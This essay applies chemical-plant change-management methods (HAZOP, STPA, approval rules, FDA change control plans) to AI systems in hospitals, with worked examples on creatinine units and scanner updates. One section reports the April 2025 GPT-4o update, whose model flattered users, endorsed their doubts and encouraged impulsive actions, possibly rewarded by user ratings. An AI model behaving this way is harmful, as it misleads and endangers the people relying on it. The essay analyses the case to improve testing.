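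In 2013 a French chemical plant was making aluminium orthophosphate by mixing phosphoric acid with aluminium hydroxide. Within five minutes of a technician adding the hydroxide, the reaction had run away, meaning that it gave off heat faster than the plant could remove it. Two tonnes of hot chemicals shot out of the reactor. The French bureau that analyses industrial accidents lists the case as ARIA 50134 and describes it in Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019).

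The hydroxide came from a new supplier and was more reactive than the old one. The plant had tested it, but mainly for particle size. Particle size was sensible to check because fine powders generally react faster than coarse ones, but powders with the same particle size can still react at different speeds. Nobody used a calorimeter, which would have measured the heat of the reaction directly.

Technicians at the plant had also noticed that the new hydroxide reacted more strongly in batches at other concentrations, but nobody had reported it. A reviewer would have had little information about the known hazards, because a new operator had recently taken over the plant and could not find the risk analysis for the process.

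After the accident, the company analysed the risks of its processes, completed its approval procedure for new raw materials, and required technicians to evaluate every deviation and record it in writing. The written record is probably the cheapest of these measures, and it might have been enough to prevent the accident, since the technicians had spotted the hazard without a laboratory.

### The sludge at CONDEA Vista

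CSB's 2001 bulletin *Management of Change* describes a change of raw material at the CONDEA Vista plant in Baltimore, which made a detergent ingredient with aluminium chloride as the catalyst. In the summer of 1998, the plant stopped adding aluminium chloride directly and instead fed in aluminium powder, which combined with hydrogen chloride in the reactor to form the catalyst. The powder was denser than aluminium chloride, and staff at first added too much of it. The stirrer could not keep it suspended, so it settled as sludge and blocked the outlet at the bottom of the reactor.

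High-pressure nitrogen and a long flush with oil both failed to clear the blockage, so staff asked a plant chemist how to dissolve the sludge. The chemist mixed fresh aluminium powder with water and saw no reaction. A sample of the sludge did react with water, giving off heat and a white gas, but the chemist still judged water suitable. The chemist and an engineer recommended adding eight parts of water to one part of solid as fast as possible, so that the water would absorb the heat.

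The gas could escape freely on the laboratory bench, but the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more sludge. When staff added the water, the control room showed a rise of 5 to 10°C and then a steady temperature, so the chemist and the engineer went home. The sensor was in a pipe where the liquid stood still, and its reading did not reflect the temperature inside the reactor.

That evening the day shift left a one-line instruction to clear the blockage with steam. The supervisors meant a short burst, but the night shift injected steam continuously, and the reactor exploded within minutes. Four people were hurt, and the damage came to about $13 million.

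The plan that the chemist had tested did not include steam, so the bench tests were only one cause. The CSB concluded that a hazard analysis could have helped staff see the problems and that they had time to do one. The plant could also have reviewed the hazards earlier, when it changed the feed. If a reviewer had asked then how a solid heavier than the old one would behave, the plant might have avoided the sludge.

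The same bulletin describes a similar misreading six weeks later at the Equilon refinery in Washington State. Sensors on the outside of a drum of tarry oil read about 230°F (110°C), and staff decided it was cool enough to open. The middle was still far hotter, and six people died in the fire. In both accidents, staff relied on a reading from the wrong place. An AI operator can make the same mistake by relying on a dashboard that shows the average score for all patients when the change affects only a few.

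### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people excessively, a behaviour usually called sycophancy. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

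OpenAI had checked the update in four main ways:

- It ran stored sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- It ran safety tests, mostly on harm that a malicious user could do, and checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved.
- A small number of users tried the update. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it.

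None of these tests measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but it had not built that research into its release tests. The model did well on the stored questions, and the trial users seemed to like it.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good figures because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

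The user trial may have given false reassurance about this hazard. People often like agreeable answers, so a flattering model can get better ratings. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of rating it had trained the model to earn. Good results were therefore not independent evidence that the model behaved well.

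In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later account, it added that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more prone to flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment. If it is right, testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem, so an operator should always test the exact combination that will go live.

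All of this is OpenAI's own account, though the company had little reason to invent a warning it had ignored. The French technicians had also noticed something that the formal tests missed. A review form should therefore have a space for anything that seemed odd, and somebody should have to explain each entry before the review can close. Good scores don't count as an explanation, though an investigation that found nothing may.

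### How a HAZOP works

Chemical companies commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to decide what to ask about a process. The British company ICI laid the basis for it in 1963. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, describe a team from different disciplines, such as process, instrument and safety engineering, sometimes with a supplier representative. The leader should have no responsibility for the process under study, and a secretary records the discussion.

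The team works through a loop:

1. Choose one part of the process, called a node, such as a pipe or a vessel.
2. Write down the design intent, meaning how that part should behave.
3. Choose a parameter, such as flow, temperature or composition.
4. Combine it with a guide word to describe a deviation. "No" and "flow" give "no flow", for example.
5. Work out possible causes and consequences, and list the existing safeguards.
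6. If these are not enough, record an action and who will carry it out.
7. Repeat with the next combination.

The seven basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Teams can add others for timing and place, such as "early", "late" and "where else". The team skips combinations that make no sense. It also considers start-up, shutdown and emergencies, because a deviation that is harmless in normal operation may be dangerous then.

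At the French plant, combining the guide word "more" with the parameter "reaction" would have given the deviation "more reaction". The team could not have told from particle sizes whether the new hydroxide would cause this, so the natural action would have been a calorimeter test.

The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), presents HAZOP as a systematic way to stimulate people's imagination, and as a supplement to sound design based on experience, such as following codes of practice, not a replacement for it. The guide words can prompt an expert to remember a hazard, but they don't help much if none of the reviewers knows the subject.

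### A HAZOP of the creatinine switch

Suppose the hospital laboratory announces that it will switch creatinine from milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) to micromoles per litre (µmol/L), which multiplies every number by 88.4. The field keeps its name and still contains a number, so software that checks only for a number will accept the new values. The hospital plans to install a converter that divides each result by 88.4 before it reaches the kidney-injury alert.

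The team consists of the alert's clinical lead, the laboratory's information manager, an interface engineer, a ward nurse and someone from the AI supplier, led by someone from another department. Their node is the feed from the laboratory to the model. The design intent is that each result reaches the model once, promptly, in mg/dL, with the right patient and sampling time. According to the hospital's record, the feed should accept values from 0.2 to 15. The table shows part of their worksheet.

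| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Existing safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other than | The converter is off, and 1.0 arrives as 88.4 | Unknown if it reaches the model; perhaps an alert for every patient | Range check rejects it | Multiply creatinine in stored cases by 88.4 and run them through a copy of the system, with the range check on and then off |
| No | The range check rejects every result, so the model gets none | The software reuses each patient's last accepted value, and the alert misses new injuries | None | Remove new creatinine results from stored cases of kidney injury and count the missed alerts |
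| As well as | The supplier's software also converts, and 1.0 arrives as 0.011 | Sick patients may look healthy | Range check rejects it | Follow 20 samples with known values from the analyser to the model |
| Part of | Two wards' own analysers still report mg/dL, and the converter divides those results too | The model has no new results for those wards | None; the range check causes the gap | Send a known sample through every analyser |
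| Reverse | The converter multiplies by 88.4, and 1.0 arrives as about 7,815 | Same as when the converter is off | Range check rejects it | Use the same 20 samples |
| Less | The converter rounds to one decimal place | Small rises look larger, and nurses get extra alerts | None | Score stored cases with and without rounding |
| Late | A correction to an old result arrives after the switch, still in mg/dL | The model keeps the uncorrected value | None; the range check rejects the correction | Send a corrected old result after the switch |
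| Where else | A drug-dose calculator reads the same feed without the converter | It treats healthy kidneys as failing and lowers the dose | None known | Search the dependency record and the interface's logs for other users |

Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 83 to 102 µmol/L, or from 0.94 to 1.15 mg/dL. The rise is 0.21 mg/dL, but rounding the values to 0.9 and 1.2 makes it look like 0.3. Doctors commonly treat a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within two days as a sign of kidney injury.

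The range check stops every wrong unit in this example, but only just. The highest value it accepts, 15, is 75 times the lowest, 0.2. The two units differ by a factor of 88.4, so no acceptable result in one unit looks like an acceptable result in the other. If the check accepts values from *L* to *U* and the units differ by a factor *k*, this works when

*k* > *U*/*L*.

A range check would not reliably catch a change of units for glucose. A hospital might accept values from 20 to 600 mg/dL, a ratio of 30, but the two common units differ by a factor of only 18, so some values would stay in range after a switch. If the laboratory switched to millimoles per litre, a dangerously high glucose of 540 mg/dL would arrive as 30. The software would accept this as 30 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, and a nurse might give sugar to a patient who needed insulin.

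The "no" row shows how a safeguard can create a hazard. The range check is meant to reject an occasional bad value, but after the switch it could reject every result. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from a professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), mentions a 2020 HAZOP in which the team considered how the system would reject bad data but not what would happen if the rejections went on for a long time. In the creatinine example, the hospital should add an alarm for a sudden fall in accepted results. Better still, the laboratory could send the unit with every number, so that the software can convert the number correctly or refuse it.

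A team can review one feed in a single session. Seven guide words and four parameters (value, unit, sampling time and patient identity) give 28 combinations. At three minutes each, these take 84 minutes, which is within the two-hour maximum that Haugen and Rausand recommend for a session. A system with ten inputs would need 14 hours, or seven sessions. For most changes, the team should study only the changed feed and whatever depends on it.

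### Choosing parameters for data

The team needs other parameters for a data feed, because flow and pressure mean little there. The Data Safety Guidance lists 24 properties of data that a system may depend on. Units come under "consistency". Other useful properties are completeness, timeliness, resolution and fidelity, which is how well the data represents the real thing.

The previous edition, SCSC (2025), gives guide words for each property. Those for consistency include "loss", "partial loss", "incorrect", "too early" and "too late". "Partial loss of consistency" would quickly lead a team to the two wards whose analysers still use the old unit. "Loss of fidelity" might prompt someone to ask whether the laboratory is also switching to the Jaffe method, which a team that thought only about units could miss.

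To claim conformance with the 2026 edition, organisations must also maintain its principles through every change and reuse of a system, and consider gradual change. Conformance is voluntary unless a contract or standard requires it. A hospital could use the list of properties without adopting the rest.

### What-if checklists, failure modes analysis and STPA

A HAZOP is not always the best method. The creatinine switch is a useful example for comparing it with three others.

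**What-if checklists** are quicker. ASEMS's *SWIFT*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, describes a structured version in which a team of four to eight thinks up "What if?" questions. They work through categories such as human error and measurement error, then use a prepared checklist to look for gaps. When studying a proposed change, they first discuss the matters listed in OSHA's rule, except authorisation.

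A nurse in a what-if session might well ask, "What if the pager goes off all night?" But the team might never think of rounding, and the omission would be hard to notice later because there is no fixed list of combinations to check against. ASEMS recommends smaller sections, and possibly a HAZOP, where controls are very complex or the consequences could be severe. What-if questions therefore suit a short review, such as one for a minor interface update that the hospital can easily undo.

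**Failure modes and effects analysis** starts with a list of components. For each one, the team records how it could fail and what would happen. Many teams then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. The method works well for failures such as a pager with a flat battery or a server that stops. It is less suited to the creatinine switch, because the analyser, the interface and the model can all work as their makers intended while the model receives the wrong number.

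Multiplying the scores can also mislead. A rare failure that could kill someone might score 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, and a common nuisance might score 3 × 6 × 3 = 54. A team that ranked risks only by the product of the scores would give them equal priority.

**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** treats safety as a control problem. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, April 2026) describes its four steps. First, the team defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, it draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what feedback each controller gets. Third, it identifies control actions that could be unsafe. Fourth, it looks for scenarios in which a person or software would take those actions.

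In the creatinine example, the nurse controls part of the patient's care and the alert provides feedback. One unsafe control action is not visiting a patient whose kidneys are failing. Suppose the converter and the range check are both off for two nights. The pager sounds constantly, so the nurse silences it. On the third day an engineer repairs the converter but does not tell the ward, so the pager stays silenced. A patient is still at risk even though the data feed now works. A HAZOP that did not look beyond the model could easily miss this hazard.

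STPA would also show that the laboratory manager controls the units but gets no feedback from the people who run the alert. Arranging that feedback could prevent problems with later changes too.

### Leveson's criticism of HAZOP

Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that older methods such as HAZOP no longer cover enough of the causes of accidents. Companies adopted these methods when most equipment was mechanical or electrical, and engineers could concentrate on parts that failed and conditions that deviated from the design. Software does not wear out, and it can cause an accident while doing exactly what its developers intended, because they misunderstood the plant or overlooked a situation. She adds that concentrating on failures and deviations also makes management of change reviews less effective.

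Her main evidence is a 2022 comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system started up, a qualified team did a HAZOP on it that produced 436 actions. The HAZOP did not predict a later hydrogen fire. The team had missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve automatically when another unit tripped, and this omission contributed to the fire. An experienced STPA team then studied the same system, using only information from before start-up and without knowing about the fire. It identified the causes and the necessary corrections with less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and in less than half the time.

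This is good evidence that STPA can find things that a competent HAZOP misses, but much weaker evidence about which method finds more overall. It concerns one system, where a HAZOP had already missed something. When a HAZOP finds a hazard and the plant removes it, there is no incident to study, so a comparison that starts from an incident is likely to make HAZOP look worse than it is. Leveson herself says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that more are needed, including on cost. She also calls HAZOP "very powerful" and credits it with covering deviations as well as failures.

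HAZOP is worth keeping for upstream changes because most of them begin as a deviation in something specific, such as a unit, a code or the sharpness of an image, and the guide words are a good way to find these deviations. The worksheet also gives the next reviewer a record of what the team considered. STPA is more useful for what happens after the model, when people and other software act on its output.

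A hospital could use both STPA and HAZOP without doubling the work. It could carry out one STPA when it first installs the system and keep the diagram of who controls what. For each full review, it could then do a HAZOP of the changed feed and use the diagram to check who acts on the output, what they believe about it, and how they would learn that it was wrong. It would also need to review the diagram whenever staff roles changed.

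### Why tests must carry more weight for AI

The main objection to borrowing these methods is that they rely on experts who can predict consequences. A chemist can often do this. Suppose a mixture releases *q* kilojoules of heat per kilogram and takes *c* kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by

Δ*T* = *q*/*c*.

With *q* = 200 and *c* = 2.5, the rise is 80°C. A mixture that starts at 60°C could reach 140°C, and if it is mostly water and the vessel is open, it will boil. The chemist can tell from this simple calculation that the hazard is serious, but still needs a calorimeter to find out how fast the mixture would heat up.

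Knowing what a neural network is for isn't enough to do a similar calculation for its response to an unfamiliar input. For example, three models that estimate the risk of kidney injury might each be trained on creatinine values up to 15, then receive a healthy patient's result as 88.4.

- A simple logistic model might calculate the risk as 1/(1 + e^(3 − 0.8*x*)), where *x* is the creatinine. The healthy patient's score would jump from 0.10 to almost exactly 1.
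- A decision tree sorts patients by a series of cut-offs. If its highest cut-off for creatinine is 4, it treats 88.4 just like 4.1, and the score might be 0.6 or 0.9.
- Many neural networks are built from pieces that respond in straight lines with bends between them. Beyond the last bend, the network's internal score continues in a straight line, which may slope up or down. Training has not settled which, because there were no patients in that region. The final score could end up near 1 or near 0.

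If the score ends up near 0, the alert doesn't fire for any patient, and nothing looks wrong. A reviewer who assumed that higher creatinine always raises the score would have predicted the opposite.

The effects of a change are even harder to predict in language models. OpenAI's staff knew how they had trained GPT-4o and what they had changed, but did not predict that the model would flatter users.

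The difference between chemistry and AI is easy to exaggerate. The chemists at CONDEA Vista and Moerdijk got important things wrong, and Shell's belief about its catalyst rested on a 1977 test under different conditions. A hospital team can also predict much of the creatinine worksheet without understanding the model, such as that the range check will reject 88.4 or that rounding will turn 0.21 into 0.3. The objection applies when an altered input reaches the model and the team has to predict its output.

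For those rows, the team should enter a guess in the "effect" column, and mark it as a guess, until someone has run the test. If no test is possible, the team should assume the worst plausible effect. This gives tests more weight than they have in many plant reviews, but the hazard review is still just as important, because a hospital can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and uses the review to choose them.

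The test should resemble real use. At CONDEA Vista, the bench experiment left out the closed vessel. An AI supplier makes a similar omission if it tests a new model on tidy questions, without the hospital's search program, documents, tools and settings. The hospital should run its cases through a copy of the whole system, from the incoming feed to the message the nurse reads. It should also insert a few known errors to confirm that the test catches them.

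### Results by subgroup, and cases that went from right to wrong

An average can hide a serious loss of accuracy for a small group. Suppose the supplier of the kidney-injury model offers a new version, and the hospital runs the old and new versions on 1,000 stored cases. It counts a result as correct if the version alerted for a patient who had a kidney injury or did not alert for a patient who had none.

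| Age | Cases | Right before | Right after | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 500 | 455 | 475 | 8 | 28 |
| 65 to 79 | 400 | 360 | 372 | 6 | 18 |
| 80 and over | 100 | 85 | 73 | 16 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 30 | 50 |

Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the new version as better, even though accuracy falls from 85% to 73% for patients aged 80 and over.

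With only 100 patients in that group, the hospital should ask whether this is chance. The two right-hand columns show that the new version changed the result for 20 of these patients, 16 of them for the worse. If changes for better and worse were equally likely, at least 16 of the 20 would be for the worse about once in 170 tries. That is fairly convincing evidence that the new version is worse for this group, provided that the hospital chose the group beforehand. If it looked through 50 groups and picked the worst, a result like this could easily be chance.

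The hazard review should therefore choose the groups and give a reason for each. Age matters because older people often have less muscle, which lowers their creatinine and can hide kidney damage. The review might choose other groups because of past problems. In the study of seven Toronto hospitals, for example, a shift in the data sharply reduced a model's performance for patients with lung disease.

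The number of cases the model got right before the update and wrong after it is useful even when no group stands out. The table shows a net gain of 20 cases, made up of 50 corrected mistakes and 30 new ones. A doctor should read all 30 new mistakes, which might take an afternoon, because 30 missed kidney injuries could be a reason to refuse the update, whereas 30 extra alerts would be a nuisance.

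New mistakes can also do more harm than old ones because people have adapted to the old ones. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI perform worse together. People learn when they can trust the system, and the update may introduce mistakes in those cases. A nurse who has learned that the alert is reliable for older patients will not be checking whether it misses any of them.

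Language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE*, Jessica Echterhoff, Fartash Faghri, Raviteja Vemulapalli and colleagues (2024) found "negative flips", cases that go from right to wrong, when developers moved a task to a newer base model, even where overall performance improved. Their training method reduced the number of flips by up to 40% in a move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A developer can apply this method, but a hospital that uses a hosted model can only count the flips and decide whether to accept them.

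A hosted model's answers vary from run to run, so some flips have nothing to do with the update. If the drug-dose assistant always gets 80 questions right and gets another 20 right half the time, about five questions would go from right to wrong between two runs of the same version, and about five would go from wrong to right. The hospital can measure this variation from the repeated runs it made when it approved the old version, then look for flips that persist over several runs of the new one.

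Even if a hospital asks *n* representative questions and finds no dangerous answers, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 safe answers, the rate could still be close to 1%, and an assistant that answers 2,000 questions a month could give up to 20 dangerous answers in that time. The upper limit is higher for any subgroup because fewer of the questions are about it. If only ten of the 300 questions are about children and all ten answers are safe, the rate for children could still be as high as 26%. A team whose hazard review has identified children's doses as the main danger should write several hundred questions about children before it spends more time on measuring the overall rate.

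## Approving changes one at a time or in advance

After the review and tests, someone has to decide whether the change goes ahead. OSHA's rule requires a plant's procedure to cover authorisation but lets the employer choose who approves changes. In 1998, staff at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, made a dangerous decision that no one outside the unit had reviewed.

### The fire at the Equilon refinery

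The refinery's coking unit turned heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products such as petrol. Hot oil flowed into a tall drum, where part of it slowly became solid coke. Once the drum was full, staff cooled it with steam and then water, opened both ends and cut the coke out.

On 24 November a storm cut off the power and the steam when one drum was only about 7% full. The power returned after two hours, but the steam took another ten. By then oil was solidifying in the pipe that led to the drum, and operators could not get steam in by the normal route. Steam usually opens passages in the tar for the cooling water, so they could not cool the drum in the usual way.

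Staff had already faced a partly filled drum in 1996. They cooled it with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for such drums, but nobody finished writing them. In 1998 the supervisor remembered the incident and told the night shift to add no water and let the drum stand. The next morning the supervisor and the operators met, without an engineer, to decide how to empty it.

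One operator suggested adding 100 barrels of water, which worried the supervisor because of what had happened in 1996. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and the sensors on its outside read far below the 800°F of a typical full drum. The group agreed to inject some steam through a hose and then open the drum. They expected toxic fumes but not a fire, so they kept the number of people small and made the workers who unbolted the ends wear breathing apparatus. When the operator lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour escaped and ignited, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors.

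According to the CSB, calculations would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool. A rough version is short. In a stiff material that does not circulate, cooling reaches a depth *L* after a time

*t* ≈ *L*²/*α*,

where *α* measures how fast heat spreads through the material. For heavy oil it is about 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. The power had failed 37 hours (about 133,000 seconds) before the fire, so the cooling had reached only about 12 centimetres into the tar. Reaching half a metre would have taken about a month. An engineer could have done this sum during the meeting. There was time to find one, since the CSB concluded that nothing about the situation required a rapid decision.

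Nobody at Equilon had installed new equipment or bought a new material, so a management of change (MOC) procedure that covered only such changes would not have applied. The CSB therefore recommends that MOC also cover abnormal situations, changes to procedures and departures from normal operating conditions. Staff can apply MOC to such departures only if their instructions give limits for normal operation and they know to call for a review when a limit is crossed.

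Hospital staff improvise around AI systems too. If the laboratory's interface fails overnight, a clerk might type creatinine results in by hand so that the kidney-injury alert keeps running. If a scanner breaks, a clinic might borrow one of a different make. Neither is likely to think of this as a change to an AI system. A simple rule would catch both: staff must call the owner of the entry before data reaches the system by a route that is not in its record.

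### Who should approve a change

The CSB advises companies to require more senior approval for more hazardous changes. The people nearest the job often know the equipment best, but they are under pressure to get it running again. A more senior manager can accept a week's lost production or pay for another test.

Seniority doesn't help if the manager shares the mistake. A refinery director who also trusted the sensors would have approved the Equilon plan. The approver therefore needs written advice from someone who can do the relevant calculation or test. American bank regulators call this scrutiny "effective challenge", which, under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. Chevron's corrosion specialists had the expertise but could not get the pipe at Richmond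 replaced, and the supervisor at Equilon could stop the job but didn't know how slowly tar cools.

The approver often can't refuse an upstream change. If a supplier is retiring a hosted model, it will do so even if the hospital objects. The hospital can only decide whether to keep its own system in use, and under what limits. A good test of whether someone is senior enough to make that decision is whether they could switch the system off tonight and pay for the staff to manage without it. A head of IT can switch off a screening AI but probably can't find a radiologist to replace it, so the decision belongs to whoever runs the screening programme.

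The level should also reflect every system that the change affects. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess risk both for each model and across models that share data or assumptions. In the earlier creatinine example, the kidney-injury alert had a range check that stopped values in the wrong units, but a drug-dose calculator read the same feed with no known protection. The risk to the calculator should determine who approves the change, even if the team that runs the alert requested it.

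One named person should approve a change, even when the hazard is serious, and the form should show whose advice that person relied on. When several people must sign, each can assume that the others have checked. Research on software teams has also found little benefit in sending changes to an outside board.

### Temporary and emergency changes

The temporary pipe at Flixborough was still in use two months later. Temporary changes tend to get less scrutiny because people expect them to end soon, and then nobody is assigned to end them.

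The CSB quotes guidance on variances, or planned departures from normal practice, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. A request for a variance should explain the departure, why it is necessary, how long it will last, the safety, health and environmental considerations, and the control measures. Managers at a suitable level should approve the request, and everyone affected should get the same written description. The one-line steam instruction at CONDEA Vista fell far short of this guidance.

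The time limit matters because the possible harm grows with every use. Suppose the drug-dose assistant has to run on a substitute model that gave 300 safe answers in testing. As calculated earlier, the model could still give up to 20 dangerous answers a month, which means up to two in three days and up to 60 in ninety days.

Every temporary change needs an expiry date, and the form should specify what happens on that date. The safest default is to return the system to its last approved state, or to stop it if that state no longer exists. Anyone who wants an extension should have to ask someone more senior than the person who approved the change and show what the review has found so far. Otherwise, staff can make a temporary change permanent by repeatedly renewing it.

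Staff make an emergency change before the review because waiting would be more dangerous. Such changes should be rare. Before making one, staff should ask whether anyone would be harmed in the time it takes to phone a specialist. At Equilon, nobody would have been. Someone might be if a supplier found a serious security flaw in a hosted model and blocked access to the model at midnight, while wards were relying on it.

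The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model before first using it, but recognises that this may not be possible when the business need is urgent. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital could similarly limit the substitute model to questions about adults and have a pharmacist check each dose.

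The following rules would suit most operators:

- Anyone on duty may stop the AI system or add a human check. Only a senior person may put an untested component into use.
- Before an emergency change, two people agree to it and write down what they are changing, why, and when the permission expires. Seventy-two hours is a reasonable maximum.
- The review starts on the next working day, led by someone who did not make the change. It requires the same evidence as if the change were still a proposal.
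- The owner lists every output produced in the meantime, so that staff can recheck them if the review finds a fault.

The first rule works only if stopping the system is safe, which isn't always true. Nurses who have relied on a kidney-injury alert for three years may have stopped checking creatinine themselves. The record should therefore describe how the ward works without the alert, and staff should occasionally practise working that way.

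The third rule is there because a change that has run for three days without trouble looks safe, as the Flixborough pipe did.

### Approval in advance: the FDA's change control plans

Reviewing every change separately is slow, and some changes recur. A scanner maker, for example, might issue new software twice a year. An operator could approve a type of change once, in advance, and specify the tests that each change of that type must pass.

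The best-developed version of this idea is the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA uses for medical devices. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device, and the FDA reviews both. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, estimates in *PCCPs* (2026) that this avoids a wait of 60 to 120 days each time. Plans are optional, and a manufacturer that has one doesn't have to make the changes in it.

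A plan has three parts.

The manufacturer lists a small number of specific planned modifications. Examples from the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) are better measured performance, compatibility with more inputs, and performance for a defined group of patients. The manufacturer also specifies whether each change is automatic or manual, whether it applies everywhere or only at certain sites, and how often updates may occur.

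The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. In the December 2024 text of the guidance, FDA asks the manufacturer to describe how it will handle data, retrain the model, measure performance, and introduce the update and inform users. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.

**The impact assessment.** This covers the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

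A manufacturer generally needs a new application if a change is not in its plan, or if it can't follow the protocol or meet the pass marks. One of the FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, concerns AI that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the model for a certain group of patients, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the source of the "right answers") from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new application. This rule is strict, but without it a manufacturer could look for a standard that its new model happened to meet.

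A plan that lets a product accept new upstream devices is already public. The Natural Cycles app uses body temperature to estimate when a woman is fertile, and many users rely on it for contraception. The company had gone through one application in 2020 to accept readings from the Oura ring and another in 2023 for the Apple Watch. In July 2024, the FDA cleared a further application, which, according to Innolitics, changed nothing in the software and proposed only a plan (FDA, 2024). The plan was titled "Predetermined Change Control Plan for New Wearables".

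Innolitics lists this as an example of using plans for more than updating AI models, but the pass marks would suit an AI system well. For example, the app must detect ovulation in at least 85.5% of the cycles in which a hormone test shows it. The lower end of the confidence interval has to reach that figure, so a good average from a small test isn't enough. If a new ring detected ovulation in 90% of 40 cycles, the lower end at 95% confidence would be about 77%, and the ring would fail. If it detected ovulation in 90% of 300 cycles, the lower end would be about 86%, and the ring would pass.

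The FDA has also authorised change plans for machine learning. It created a product category for software that measures features in medical images and includes a change plan from the start. Labels for these products must describe the compatible imaging hardware, the changes made so far and how users will hear about new ones.

### A scanner update the AI's maker did not choose

Suppose an American hospital uses a breast-screening AI, and the maker of the hospital's scanners releases an upgrade like the one in Grampian, after which the AI there recalled far more women. A change control plan would only partly help.

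The 2024 text of the FDA guidance covers AI software "that the manufacturer intends to modify over time". The upgrade modifies only the scanner, so the AI's manufacturer has nothing to submit. But the manufacturer may want to respond by declaring the new scanner version compatible or by setting a new threshold, and a plan can cover that response. FDA lists different makes, models or versions of an imaging system among the changes that may be suitable for a plan.

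If the AI's manufacturer gets images from the new software, tests the AI on them and updates its label before the hospital upgrades, the hospital can upgrade safely. If the hospital upgrades first, the AI will be reading images on which nobody has tested it. The plan shortens this untested period because the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for the FDA, but it doesn't protect the hospital in the meantime. If the label lists compatible scanners by make and model but not by software version, the upgraded scanner will still appear to be covered.

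A manufacturer without a suitable plan can apply for clearance in the ordinary way. On 15 June, the FDA cleared a new version of Saige-Dx, DeepHealth's breast-screening AI, that added support for Siemens machines (FDA, 2026). DeepHealth had tested it on 2,425 mammograms, including 509 from Siemens machines. The main requirement was that the AI separate cancers from healthy cases about as well with the Siemens images included as without them, as measured by AUROC.

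This is reasonable evidence that the AI can read Siemens images. But the earlier experiments with different scanners showed that an AI can keep its AUROC while its old threshold stops working. A plan for scanner updates should therefore also set a pass mark for the recall rate at the threshold the clinic uses.

For changes that don't need the regulator's permission, a hospital can write its own plan in the FDA's format. The example below is fictional and uses the earlier normal recall rate of 11%.

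| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change covered | Minor software updates from the scanner's maker, with no new hardware; at most two a year |
| Protocol | Upgrade one scanner. Run the AI on the next 400 screens while two human readers decide every case without seeing its results |
| Pass mark | The AI would have recalled between 32 and 56 of the 400 women (8% to 14%) |
| Impact | Higher scores mean unnecessary recalls. Lower scores mean missed cancers, which take much longer to notice |
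| If it fails | The AI stays off for that scanner, and the update gets a full review |

An update that has no effect will still fail by chance about one time in twenty. A rise to 30%, as in Grampian, would almost certainly fail. A rise to 18% would pass only about 2% of the time, but a rise to 15% would pass about 31% of the time. A programme that can't accept a rise to 15% needs more than 400 screens, and 400 already take one scanner about five weeks.

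This test also gives almost no information about missed cancers, because 400 screens contain only about three cancers. The hospital should ask the AI's manufacturer for results on a large set of known cancers imaged with the new software. If the manufacturer has no such results, the update is a poor candidate for approval in advance.

Updates that pass should still count towards the five changes that trigger a full review.

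### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Article 3(23), as adopted in 2024, defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after it is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. (A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.) The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

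This leaves room for something like the FDA's plans, but the Act gives much less detail about what a plan should contain.

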